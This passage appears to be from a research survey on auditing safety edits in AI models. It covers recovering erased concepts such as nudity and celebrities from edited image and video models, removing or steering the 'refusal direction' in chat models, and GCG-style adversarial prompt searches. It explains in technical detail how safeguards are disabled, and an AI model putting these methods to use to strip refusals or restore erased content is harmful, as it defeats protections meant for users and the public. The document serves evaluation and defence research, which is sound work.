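Here $h$ and $h'$ are the activations in the network's own units, $\pi$ holds $\mu_{N,i}$ for the chosen features and zero for all others, $\sigma$ restores the original scale of each number, and $\alpha$ sets the strength, up to 32. Shi and colleagues added the same vector at every position of the picture and at each of the 50 denoising steps, whatever the prompt. As a control, they shuffled the same values onto an equal number of randomly chosen features. If any strong enough change to the activations brought cats back, the control would too.

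### Which concepts came back

All the main tests used Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table gives the share of test images in which an automated detector found the concept, first with the audit's vector and then with the random one. ESD-u is a version of ESD that does not change the layers connecting the prompt to the picture, and UCE edits those layers with a single calculation.

| Concept | Original model | ESD-x | ESD-u | UCE |
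|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 100% | 74% / 0% | 10% / 0% | 76% / 0% |
| Bicycle | 100% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| Nudity | 91% | 71% / 6% | 48% / 0% | 59% / 5% |
| Seurat's style | 84% | 94% / 0% | 55% / 0% | 78% / 0% |
| Van Gogh's style | 68% | 12% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 15% / 0% |
| Monet's style | 47% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Pikachu | 100% | 9% / 3% | 3% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

The figure for cats under ESD-x is 14 of 19 images. Shi and colleagues call a concept recovered if the audit's vector beats the random one by at least 20 percentage points and the difference is significant in a paired statistical test. By this rule they recovered 26 of the 28 combinations involving objects or nudity, but only 14 of the 39 involving painting styles or copyrighted characters and logos. Monet's style stayed at zero under all six erasers, but the detector had recognised it in fewer than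 half of the original model's images, so there was less to recover.

These figures somewhat overstate how well the audit works. Shi and colleagues ran it twice on every combination, with two ways of choosing the three places in the network, and the table shows the better of the two results. On their own, the two versions recovered 22 and 37 of the 67 combinations. Shi and colleagues also made some design choices after seeing test results, and they describe the whole comparison as exploratory.

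They therefore rebuilt the audit for cats under UCE, fixed every setting in advance and generated 48 new images without screening the cases. The detector found a cat in 7 of them, compared with none of the images made with the random vector and 21 of the original model's. The effect is real but much weaker than the 76% in the table, even allowing for the original model's lower score. In a trial on a newer model, FLUX.1-schnell, with a dog breed as the erased concept, the detector found the breed in 11 of 48 images with the audit's vector, 8 with the random one and 6 with neither. These counts barely differ.

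The detectors also counted some images as successes that a human viewer might not. Every test prompt for bicycles also asked for a person. But in the version of the audit with the perfect scores, repeated bicycle frames filled the picture, and the same detector found a person in only 1% of the images. For Seurat's style under ESD-x, Shi and colleagues added "a pointillist painting" to the classifier's list of labels. The audit's success rate fell from 94% to 19%, while the original model's fell only from 88% to 75%, so the vector had brought back Seurat's dots but little else of his style.

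The results were stronger for cats. Three people looked at images from the UCE-edited model, and at least two of them recognised a cat in 12 of the 20 images generated with the audit's vector, compared with 2 of the 20 generated with the random vector. In 10 of those 12 images, the rest of the scene also matched the prompt.

### Did the test recover the cat or supply it?

The random control shows that the direction of the vector matters. But it can't show whether the cat came from the edited model or from the vector, because the vector came from the original model, which could draw cats. The vector holds part of the average difference between the original model's activations for cats and for dogs. If an edited model had lost the concept of cats but could still draw dogs, that difference might be almost enough to make it draw a cat again.

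Some of the results fit this explanation. Shi and colleagues gave an earlier version of the cat vector to the ESD-x model along with 40 prompts for dogs. The detector found cats in 29 of the images, compared with 3 with a random vector and 2 with no vector. The vector could therefore produce cats even when the prompts were for dogs. When they altered the chosen features without adding the original model's values, no cats came back.

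Other results suggest that part of the concept had survived. The vector is identical for every scene, so it can't contain the layout of any particular picture. The edited model has to generate the animal's shape and pose and fit the animal into the street or garden. The choice of features also mattered. In the version of the audit that recovered 22 combinations, vectors built from weakened features succeeded 22% of the time on average, compared with 4% for vectors built from features that had kept their response.

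But other features can be a better guide than the weakened ones. On the 48 new cat cases, Shi and colleagues also tried features chosen by the method of SAeUron, an earlier technique that looks for features especially active on the target and needs no comparison with the edited model. The detector found 21 cats with these features and 8 with the weakened features chosen by the audit.

Shi and colleagues leave open whether the erasure only weakened the concept's signal, the vector bypasses a blocked route, or the model assembles the concept from information in the vector.

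A test that supplies less information gives clearer evidence of what the model can still draw. Shi and colleagues also ran a search that uses neither the original model nor a picture of the target. It keeps the ordinary prompt, tries 24 settings of the random noise in the drawing process and saves the best image. This recovered a cat in every test case for ESD-x, so that model could evidently still draw cats. In the earlier screening, ESD-x had already drawn the cat, by a lenient cutoff, in 37% of the cases where the original model behaved as required. For UCE, the noise search succeeded in only 8% of cases, against 76% for SAE-Audit. The higher rate came from adding the vector, so it remains unclear how much of the cat concept was still in the model. Picking the best of 24 images also gives the detector more chances to report a cat wrongly, so the low figure for UCE is stronger evidence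 than the high one for ESD-x.

### Learning a new word for the concept

Concept Inversion (Pham and colleagues, 2024) searches for a new input instead of changing activations. It builds on textual inversion, a way to teach an image model a new word from a few pictures. *M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The tester freezes the model's weights and adjusts an embedding $e$, the list of numbers that stands for an invented word, to lower the denoising error on the reference pictures. UnlearnDiffAtk lowers the same error with real tokens, whereas $e$ need not match a real word. The invented word then works in new prompts.

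In Shi and colleagues' comparison, Concept Inversion learned each word from 25 of the original model's pictures and recovered 56 of the 67 combinations. It recovered Van Gogh's style from ESD-x in every test image, but *TINA+* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports only 8% for the same kind of attack on ESD. The test pictures differed, but much of the gap probably comes from the classifiers used to identify the style. Shi and colleagues used one with five labels, which they say tends to label any field of thick brushstrokes a Van Gogh, while Xiang and colleagues used one with 129 styles.

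In *PROBE*, Xie, Zhang and Liu (2026) apply the idea to models that generate video. They learn up to five invented tokens per concept and argue that, because the weights stay frozen, anything that comes back must already have been in the weights. But the embedding also stores information, which it learns from reference videos made by the model before erasure. A few tokens can't store a whole video, but they may store a description of the concept. A model that had never seen Pikachu could probably draw something close to it from a prompt for a yellow cartoon animal with pointed ears and red cheeks.

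PROBE's training objective adds a second term, which compares the model's estimate of the finished video with the reference:

$$L = \lVert n - \Phi_\theta(z_t, e)\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert \hat z_0(e) - z_0\rVert^2$$

Here $z_0$ is the encoded reference video and $\hat z_0(e)$ is the model's estimate of it. Without this term, the tokens for "dog" may come to represent things that often appear with dogs, such as grass and leashes. On CogVideoX-2B, an open video model edited with T2VUnlearning, the share of frames with nudity was 19.63% before any probing, 22.16% with probing but without the term, and 28.90% with the term added. The term improves the test, but it also ties the tokens more closely to what the original model generated.

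The 28.90% came from training that started at the erased concept's own token. When Xie and colleagues started from a random embedding, the result was 19.43%, no better than without probing. If the reference videos could supply the concept by themselves, a random start should probably have worked too. This suggests that erasure had weakened an existing link, although the training may instead have got stuck after a bad start.

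How much nudity PROBE recovered depended on how the eraser worked. Two of the erasers leave the model's weights unchanged: NegPrompt, which uses a prompt to specify what to avoid, and SAFREE, which reduces the concept's influence during generation. Under both, PROBE brought nudity on CogVideoX-2B back to the original rate of 56%. T2VUnlearning does change the weights, and PROBE raised the nudity rate under it only from 11.12% to 12.40%, on the larger CogVideoX-5B.

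Xie and colleagues conclude that every method they tested left some measurable capacity to generate the removed concept, but their human ratings do not always support this. For celebrities on CogVideoX-2B, a face-recognition score rose slightly after probing, from 0.268 to 0.283 for Barack Obama and from 0.262 to 0.297 for Donald Trump. But people's average rating of whether the celebrity was recognisable fell from 0.825 to 0.550. Human ratings for objects also fell under NegPrompt and T2VUnlearning, although the object classifier's scores rose.

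### Starting from a picture

TINA+ does without words altogether. It takes a picture of the erased concept and works backwards through the denoising steps, with an empty prompt, to find a starting noise from which the edited model would redraw the picture. If $z_t = a_t z_0 + s_t n$ is the encoded picture with noise mixed in, an exact backward step satisfies

$$z_t = \frac{a_t}{a_{t-1}}\,z_{t-1} + b_t\,\Phi_\theta(z_t, \varnothing)$$

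where the noise schedule fixes $a_t$, $s_t$ and $b_t$. The unknown $z_t$ is on both sides, so the tester can't calculate it directly. The usual shortcut feeds $z_{t-1}$ to the network instead, but without a prompt the small errors add up until the picture is lost. TINA+ starts from the shortcut and then adjusts $z_t$ by gradient descent until the two sides agree.

The danger is that the starting noise can encode the picture. In Stable Diffusion 1.4 the noise consists of 16,384 numbers, exactly as many as the encoded picture, whereas the embedding of one token has 768. Xiang and colleagues found that even a network with random, untrained weights could rebuild recognisable pictures of Taylor Swift this way. A network that always predicted zero noise could do the same. Each backward step would only shrink the encoded picture a little, because $a_t$ is smaller than $a_{t-1}$, so the supposed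 noise would be a faint copy of the picture, which the forward steps would enlarge again.

Such a copy has too little energy, meaning the sum of the squares of its numbers. For a picture with real noise mixed in, the expected energy is

$$m_t = a_t^2\,\lVert z_0\rVert^2 + s_t^2\,D$$

where $D$ is the number of entries. TINA+ adds a penalty whenever the energy falls more than ten standard deviations below this value. It also replaces the first tenth of the backward path, where the calculation is least stable, with a direct mix of the picture and real noise. In the examples that Xiang and colleagues show, the untrained network then no longer produced faces that the identity detector recognised. On ordinary Stable Diffusion the penalty made almost no difference, so it does not seem to disturb plausible routes.

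With this safeguard in place, TINA+ recovered nudity from eight edited models in 91.7% of cases on average, compared with 57.5% for UnlearnDiffAtk. For AdvUnlearn, which trains against adversarial prompts, the rates were 92.4% and 23.2%. NudeNet classified the images, so these rates may include many false positives. For four kinds of object, TINA+'s average recovery rates ranged from 75% to 89.5%.

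The energy test catches one way of cheating, but 16,384 numbers can have the right total energy and still encode a picture. An untrained network is also a weak control. A stronger one would be a model that generates good images but was never trained on the concept. Such a model might also reproduce a picture of the concept, since image editors use the same kind of backward search to load real photographs into a model. However, this kind of reconstruction can fail, as when a text-free search did not recover Van Gogh's style from VisualErase, the eraser that trains on edited pictures. TINA+ therefore gives good evidence that an edited model can still process pictures of the concept, but weaker evidence that it could generate one unaided.

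*M-ErasureBench* puts the different kinds of input side by side. Weng and colleagues erased ten everyday categories, such as airplanes, with three methods, and measured how often a detector still found them:

| Input | Original model | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompts | 96.1% | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Adversarial prompts | 95.0% | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |

Adversarial prompts gained nothing on Receler, probably because it trains against them. Weng and colleagues instead gave no prompt and started from noise that they had computed by working backwards from a picture. In models without adversarial training, this brought the concept back more than 90% of the time.

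They accept that this noise preserves information about the concept, and the results of their proposed defence support this. Partway through image generation, the defence finds the region where the concept is taking shape and overwrites it with fresh noise. This lowered the rate of recovery by up to 40%. If the recovered object had come entirely from the weights, the model might have drawn it again in the overwritten region, so much of it probably came from the input.

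### From the inside of a model to its prompts

Recovering a concept from inside a model does not show that a prompt could recover it, even when the concept was certainly there. A prompt affects the picture only through the text encoder, and real words can produce only a small share of the encodings and activations that a tester can set directly. For example, no prompt can add one fixed vector at three chosen places in the network, at every position and step. After STEREO had erased three celebrities, all five prompt-based attacks that Xiang and colleagues tried failed every time, while TINA+ succeeded in 94%, 46% and 64% of cases.

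The two kinds of test do not rank models in the same order. In one of Shi and colleagues' comparisons, SAE-Audit recovered cats from UCE in 76% of cases and UnlearnDiffAtk in 45%, but for nudity under ESD-x the rates were 41% and 88%. Internal recovery matters most for models whose weights anyone can download, because an attacker can then make the same changes as the tester, which customers of a hosted service usually can't do. Researchers have studied in language models whether tampering inside a model predicts what prompts will achieve.

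A failed recovery proves even less. SAE-Audit never recovered Monet's style, but Shi and colleagues also tried a simpler vector, the average difference between the activations for Monet prompts and for realist ones, without picking out features. After ESD-u had erased the style, the detector classified 88% of the images made with this vector as Monet, a higher share than for the original model's own images. The images had Monet's brushwork but lacked a proper composition, so 88% overstates the recovery, but it shows that SAE-Audit's failure depended on the choice of vector. The choice of places in the network matters as much. For bicycles under ESD-u, one set of three places gave a success rate of 3% and another gave 100%.

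These later successes may have introduced the concepts they appeared to recover. The video models are a clearer case, because NegPrompt and SAFREE don't change any weights, so the concepts are certainly still there. Across ten kinds of object, a classifier recognised the object in 56.2% of videos from the unedited CogVideoX-2B. PROBE raised the rate only from 25.0% to 35.0% under NegPrompt, and from 14.5% to 19.5% under SAFREE. For French horns under SAFREE, it reached 10.9%, compared with 80.3% for the unedited model, which has the same weights. Xie and colleagues therefore treat a failed recovery as evidence of resistance to learned embeddings, not as proof that the concept was removed.

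## The refusal direction in language models, and prompts searched for against it

A chat model's activations differ between harmful and harmless requests before it writes the first word of its reply. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) traced much of this difference to one direction in activation space, in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Removing the direction stopped the models from refusing most harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

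Users without the weights would need a prompt with the same effect, which is much harder to find.

### The difference between two averages

Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They recorded the activations at the last tokens of the input, which belong to the chat template, the fixed markers that separate the user's message from the model's answer. At a given layer and token position, the candidate direction is the difference between the average activations for the two sets:

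$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

Individual prompts also differ in topic, length and wording, but much of this variation cancels out in the averages. Each layer and token position gives a candidate direction. Arditi and colleagues compared the candidates on 64 more prompts and kept the one that best stopped refusals when removed and caused them when added, with little other change in the model's behaviour.

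To remove the direction, they first scale it to length 1 and call the result $\hat r$. The product $\hat r \cdot x$ then measures how far an activation $x$ extends along the direction, and removal subtracts exactly that much:

$$x' = x - (\hat r \cdot x)\,\hat r$$

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and the average was $(5, 5)$ for harmful prompts and $(2, 1)$ for harmless ones. The difference is $r = (3, 4)$, which has length 5, so the refusal direction is $\hat r = (0.6, 0.8)$. A new harmful prompt with activation $(9, 2)$ has a component of $0.6 \times 9 + 0.8 \times 2 = 7$ along this direction. Removing that component means subtracting $7 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 5.6)$, which leaves $(4.8, -3.6)$. The result has no component along the refusal direction, and its component at right angles to it is still 6 units long.

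Adding the direction means adding $r$ itself, which moves the harmless average $(2, 1)$ onto the harmful average $(5, 5)$. Removing the direction subtracts whatever amount brings a prompt's component along $r$ to zero, which is 7 units for the new prompt but only 2 for the harmless average, so it does not simply reverse the addition. In a real model each activation has thousands of numbers, so removal leaves nearly all of the other information intact.

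Arditi and colleagues removed the direction at every layer and token, because a later layer could otherwise write it back. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. Removing the direction sharply reduced refusals and led to unsafe answers. To add the direction, they changed only the layer it came from. When they then asked Gemma 7B for the health benefits of yoga, it replied that the information could be dangerous.

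### What removal leaves behind

The same removal can also be made permanent by editing the weights, which costs less than $5 of computing for a model with 70 billion parameters. Arditi and colleagues tested the edited models on 159 harmful requests, with and without each model's default system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation), and used HarmBench's classifier to judge the responses. The figures for unedited models are from tests with the system prompt.

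| Model | Unedited | Edited, with system prompt | Edited, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Llama 2's system prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, while Qwen's is minimal. The Llama 2 models may therefore have a second way of refusing, by following written instructions, that does not depend on the removed direction. Further tests suggested that the content of the system prompts did not fully explain the difference between the two families, and that they may respond differently to system prompts in general. But anyone with the weights can leave the system prompt out.

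The edit did little other damage. In the largest model of each of the five families, scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, changed by at most 1.4 percentage points. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Some of its questions are about conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss.

In a replication in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), removing one direction also had a large but incomplete effect. The refusal rate fell from 68% to 20% on harmful requests and stayed at zero on harmless ones.

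Arditi and colleagues describe their result as an existence proof. They chose the direction using rules of thumb and do not claim to know what it means. They named it the "refusal direction" for its effect, but it might represent harm or danger instead.

### Steering eight newer models

*Breaking Bad* (Agarwal, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) audited eight open models by steering them with vectors computed by two methods. Universal Steering trains a predictor on labelled prompts at each layer, finds the direction the predictor is most sensitive to, and steers every layer. Representation Engineering compares contrasting pairs of prompts, takes the main axis of their differences, and steers only the most influential layers.

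The strength of the steering matters in both. A model steered too weakly still refuses, and one steered too strongly writes gibberish. Agarwal and colleagues used ten requests to look for a strength in between at which each model complied most often, and then tested it on 100 new requests:

| Model | Universal Steering | Representation Engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 57% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91% | 83% |
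| GPT-oss-20B | 94% | 76% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 2% | 59% |
| Qwen3-32B | 57% | 82% |
| Phi4-3.8B | 1% | 67% |
| Phi4-14B | 55% | 0% |

Only GPT-oss-120B, the larger of OpenAI's two open models in the audit, resisted both methods. The search found no usable strength for it, because the model went from mostly refusing to mostly writing gibberish, so its two zeros reflect a failed search.

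The two methods rank the two Phi models' vulnerability in opposite orders. The results also show no consistent relationship between size and vulnerability. The larger Llama and Qwen models were more vulnerable than the smaller ones under both methods, while the larger GPT-oss model was less vulnerable than the smaller one.

The percentages measure compliance according to one AI judge, Grok-4, which also generated the test requests. Grok-4 counted an answer from Qwen3-0.6B as compliance even though it repeated itself and contained nothing usable. Some of the steered models may therefore have stopped refusing without giving an attacker much help.

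This audit also lacked the comparison with random vectors that SAE-Audit had. *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* (2026) reports a test that included this control, using 60 harmful requests on five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Steering along a model's own refusal direction had a significantly different effect from steering along a random vector of the same size only in Qwen2.5-7B. The test used a single middle layer and few requests, so it could easily have missed smaller effects.

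Training may explain some of the differences between models. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports that teaching a model to begin its refusals in varied ways can spread refusal over more directions, which weakens attacks that remove only one direction.

All these rates describe steered models, although researchers can also use steering to help estimate how rarely an unsteered model gives the same answers.

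### Is one direction enough?

Arditi and colleagues showed that removing one direction can prevent most refusals in many models. Their result doesn't establish whether removing other directions could do the same, or whether every kind of refusal depends on this one.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by gradient descent instead of averaging. Their objective has three terms:

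$$L = \lambda_1 L_{\text{remove}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{add}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{retain}}$$

The first term falls when removing the direction makes the model answer harmful requests, and the second falls when adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. The third rises when removing the direction changes the model's answers to harmless requests. Training gave a more precise direction than taking the difference in averages. Gemma 2 9B scored 61.1 on TruthfulQA unmodified, 52.8 with the difference in averages removed and 56.7 with the trained direction removed. Across seven models, removing the trained direction lowered the TruthfulQA score about 40% less than removing the difference in averages.

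Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for whole regions of such directions. They trained several vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ at right angles to one another, so that every mixture with non-negative weights would also control refusal:

$$r = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i b_i, \qquad w_i \ge 0$$

These mixtures form a cone. A cone built from two vectors contains every direction in the quarter-turn between them. The weights can't be negative because a negative weight would turn a push towards refusal into a push away from it. All the models tested had cones of up to five dimensions, although the weakest of the 256 directions sampled from each cone became less effective as the number of dimensions grew. In the Qwen 2.5 family, larger models had cones of higher dimension, perhaps because their activations contain more numbers and so have room for more separate directions.

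A cone is not proof of several mechanisms, because vectors at right angles can still affect the same later computation. Wollschläger and colleagues trained a direction at right angles to the difference in averages and found that removing either one weakened the other in later layers. They therefore defined a stricter form of independence. Two directions $a$ and $b$ are independent if removing $b$ leaves the alignment between the activations and $a$ unchanged at every layer $\ell$, and the same holds with $a$ and $b$ exchanged:

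$$\cos(x^{(\ell)}, a) = \cos(x^{(\ell)}_{\text{without } b}, a)$$

Here $\cos$ is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

Wollschläger and colleagues found several directions that roughly met this condition and still controlled refusal. Each new direction was less effective than those before it, but in Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of them together worked better than removing the difference in averages. Removing several differences in averages from different layers gave no such improvement. This is good evidence that refusal depends on more than one mechanism. However, they trained all the directions to produce the same target answers, which came from models with the difference in averages removed. Gradient descent can also find a vector that changes a model's behaviour through a mechanism the model rarely uses on real prompts.

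Joad, Hawasly and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the two sides in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026). They computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of dangerous requests, of incomplete questions and of requests that treat the model as a person. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were almost at right angles. But adding any of them had nearly the same effect. As the strength of the added direction increased, the model refused more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusals.

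Removing directions separated the kinds of refusal more clearly. Without the safety direction, the models rarely refused dangerous requests, but they still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete, ambiguous or beyond their abilities. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds suppressed refusals much more broadly. So removing one vector may be enough for an attacker who only wants to stop safety refusals, but that vector does not account for all the reasons a model declines.

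### Harm, refusal and the success of attacks

The difference in averages can't by itself distinguish refusal from harmfulness, because a safety-trained model refuses most harmful prompts and answers most harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues separated the two by reading activations at different tokens. They also found that steering along either direction makes a model refuse harmless instructions, so refusals alone can't distinguish the directions.

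*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports the same separation in a newer model, GPT-OSS, where the harm and refusal directions have a cosine similarity of only 0.16, or an angle of about 81 degrees. As a defence, *HARC* proposes fine-tuning the model to couple the two directions, so that recognising harm leads more reliably to refusal.

In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests, for a reported total of 10,800 attempts, and tested them on five open models. They then trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to predict from the last token of the prompt whether an attempt would get past refusal. On attack methods that appeared in the training data, the probes were over 80% accurate for three of the models and at least 70% accurate for the other two, compared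 with 50% for guessing.

The probes did much worse on new attack methods. Kirch and colleagues took the ten most successful attacks and left out one at a time during training. Average accuracy on the attack left out was usually below 70%, and in many cases it was worse than guessing. The probes had probably learned in part to recognise particular attacks, which helps only when the same attacks appear again. Probes for the Mistral model, which had no explicit safety training, transferred better.

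Kirch and colleagues also compared linear probes, which read a single direction, with small neural networks, which can combine features in more complicated ways. Both predicted success about equally well, but the networks were better guides for changing the model's behaviour. Among changes that barely affected MMLU scores, the most effective nearly doubled the success rate on harmful requests. Changes in the opposite direction reduced harmful compliance more than simple safety fine-tuning on the same data did.

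Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks exploit different nonlinear features, which are specific to each model. They don't rule out a universal feature that their probes could not detect. Their findings are compatible with those of Arditi and colleagues, who studied how a model refuses rather than how a prompt avoids refusal. Many kinds of prompt might suppress the same refusal direction in different ways. A defence that monitors for known attacks could then miss a new one, even if every attack ultimately suppresses that direction.

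### Why a prompt is harder to find than a vector

As with image models, a change to activations may not correspond to any feasible change in the input, as Noirot Ferrand, Beugin and colleagues (2025) note in *Targeting Alignment*. A vector can change one property of an activation without changing the others, but words that reduce the refusal signal will also change other properties, such as how the model represents the request.

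Text is also hard to search, because a token can only be replaced whole and even short strings have too many combinations to try.

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, made this kind of search practical. It looks for a string of tokens which, added to a harmful request, makes the model likely to begin with a particular agreeable opening $y^*$. If $x$ is the request with the added string, the objective is

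$$\min_x\; -\log \pi(y^* \mid x)$$

Zou and colleagues searched for a string that makes the model begin its answer by agreeing to the request and repeating it. If they had targeted only an agreeable first word, the string could have succeeded by changing the subject. If they had targeted a complete harmful answer, the string would have been less likely to work for other requests, since even one request has many possible answers. Once a model begins this way, it often goes on to give the harmful answer because, as Qi and colleagues found, safety training had mostly affected the first few tokens of an answer.

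On the open model Vicuna, GCG produced harmful behaviour for 99 of 100 requests. It produced the exact target text for 88, compared with 25 for the best earlier method. Strings that Zou and colleagues optimised on open models also worked on some commercial ones, with success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% on PaLM-2 and 2.1% on Claude. White-box access to one model can therefore reveal failures in another whose weights are secret. These models date from 2023, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems.

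GCG's objective is defined only on the model's output, but the strings it finds can suppress the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues studied one such string on Qwen 1.8B with 128 harmful instructions. The string reduced the refusal signal to about the level of harmless prompts, while random strings of the same length left it high. In the eight attention heads (parallel units of an attention module) that contributed most to the direction, the string shifted attention from the harmful instruction to itself.

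Wollschläger and colleagues used GCG to test whether prompts could also suppress one of their independent directions. They added a term for this to the usual objective, which rewards an agreeable opening to the response. The resulting strings greatly weakened the direction and got past refusal 36% of the time, about as often as removing the direction itself. Because the search also optimized for an agreeable opening, the experiment doesn't show how many of the successes came from suppressing the direction.

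Li, Wang and Mao (2025) found in *LARGO* that models can put optimised internal states into words, which is another way to turn activations into text.

### Attacking part of the model

Noirot Ferrand and colleagues start from the idea that safety training embeds a classifier in the model, which sorts requests into those to answer and those to refuse. To approximate it, they keep only the first part of the model's layers, $f_{\text{part}}$, and train a simple linear classifier $C$ on that part's activations. The aim is to match the decision $R$ of the full model $f$ for every prompt $x$:

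$$C(f_{\text{part}}(x)) = R(f(x))$$

The training labels record what the full model did, whether or not it was right. If the model wrongly refuses a harmless question, a good approximation should reproduce the mistake.

They tested this on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and measured agreement with the F1 score, which is 1 when there are no errors and falls with both missed and false refusals. With 20% of the layers, the best approximations scored above 0.8, but this was on ordinary prompts from a familiar dataset, which is an easy test. On a different dataset, some approximations needed about half the layers to do well. Approximations of Llama 2 also needed more than half the layers before they misclassified over 90% of the adversarial prompts that had succeeded against the full model.

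Noirot Ferrand and colleagues then aimed GCG's search at the approximate classifier instead of the full model. The search no longer needed a particular opening sentence, only a prompt that the classifier would misclassify as one the model answers. When the classifier used half of Llama 2's layers, 70% of the resulting prompts also worked on the full model, compared with 22% when the search attacked the full model directly. Each search took 350 seconds instead of 850 and used 14 gigabytes of memory instead of 31. *Refusal Before Decoding* (2026) also found that a model's early and middle layers contain enough information about refusal to guide a faster search.

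Attacking part of a model can work better than attacking all of it because the objective is simpler. A model can comply with a request in many ways, but GCG's usual objective rewards only one. The later layers also prepare the wording of the answer, which may obscure the safety signal. The separation between safe and unsafe prompts was greatest in the middle of the network and then declined.

However, Llama 2 was the most favourable case. The direct attack already succeeded against Granite 3.1 on 91% of requests and against Qwen 2.5 on 94%, which left little room for improvement. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues also counted an attack as successful if the full model complied instead of refusing, and did not measure whether its answers were harmful.

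A developer could use the extracted classifier to reject unsafe requests before the model writes anything, or train the model against attacks on it.

### Aiming the search at the refusal direction

Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, replaced GCG's target opening with the refusal direction itself. Their broadest objective looks for a string that minimises the refusal signal, averaged over all $L$ layers and all $P$ token positions:

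$$\min_x\; \frac{1}{LP} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{p=1}^{P} \big(h_p^{(\ell)}(x) \cdot \hat r\big)^2$$

Here $h_p^{(\ell)}(x)$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $p$. Because the signal is squared, the search brings it close to zero instead of reversing it. Narrower objectives cover a single layer and position, every position at one layer, or every layer at one position.

The experiments used Llama 2 7B, with the same number of search steps for every objective. Cakar and colleagues scored the answers in three ways. The first counts an answer as a success if it contains none of a list of refusal phrases, and the other two use the Llama Guard and HarmBench classifiers to detect harmful content:

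| Method | No refusal phrase | Llama Guard | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| Direction removed from activations | 98% | 54% | 62% |
| GCG | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Search at one layer and position | 84% | 6% | 4% |
| Search at one layer, all positions | 81% | 3% | 1% |
| Search at all layers, one position | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Search at all layers and positions | 91% | 9% | 1% |

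Measured by the phrase count, suppressing the signal everywhere worked better than suppressing it at one site. Cakar and colleagues suggest that refusal may be distributed over the whole network, or that a broader objective may simply give the search more information. The intermediate results don't clearly support either explanation, since suppressing the signal in all layers at one position did no better than GCG.

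The comparison is much less impressive on the other two scores. Without an attack, 39% of answers already contained no listed refusal phrase, but neither classifier labeled any of them harmful. The broadest search raised that share to 91%, but Llama Guard labeled only 9% of answers harmful and HarmBench 1%. The single-site search did slightly better than the broadest one on HarmBench. Each objective produced one string for the whole test, so differences of a few points could easily be due to chance.

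Removing the refusal direction from the activations produced far more harmful content, 62% by HarmBench's count. One possible reason is that removal leaves the request intact, whereas an added string can draw the model's attention away from it, as in Arditi and colleagues' experiment. The model might then stop refusing but also lose track of what the user wanted. The search was also short, and a longer one might find better strings. Removing the direction showed that Llama 2 could still produce the content, but the search found almost no prompts that made it do so.

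Cakar and colleagues also report that larger models resisted their attacks, but this evidence comes from a different search, which used an output-based objective, like GCG's, and ran about 33 times faster. By the phrase count, it succeeded on 57.7% of requests for the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, 33.6% for the 4-billion-parameter model and none for the 12-billion-parameter model. The smallest model, with 270 million parameters, scored 100%, but only because its answers had become incoherent.

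They suggest that larger models may represent refusal in a more distributed way, but they did not measure this in Gemma 3 and had limited computing power for the search. In the steering audit, the larger Llama and Qwen models were easier to steer than the smaller ones, so resistance to a short prompt search does not necessarily mean that refusal is harder to disable from inside.

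## Tampering with weights and activations to predict what prompts can do

When a search finds no adversarial prompt, the tester can't tell whether none exists or the search was too weak. A prompt affects the answer only through the activations it produces, so a tester who can change activations directly might cover many prompts at once, including ones nobody has thought of. In principle, the tester could prove that no prompt makes the model fail.

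### A set that contains every prompt

Let $h(x)$ be all the activations that a prompt $x$ produces at one layer, and let $F(h)$ be the harmfulness of what the rest of the model computes from them. Suppose a set $S$ contains $h(x)$ for every possible prompt, as well as the activations that arise while the model is writing its answer. Then

$$\max_x F(h(x)) \;\le\; \max_{h \in S} F(h)$$

If even the worst activation in $S$ is harmless, no prompt can cause a failure. $S$ also contains activations that no prompt produces, but these can only make the test stricter.

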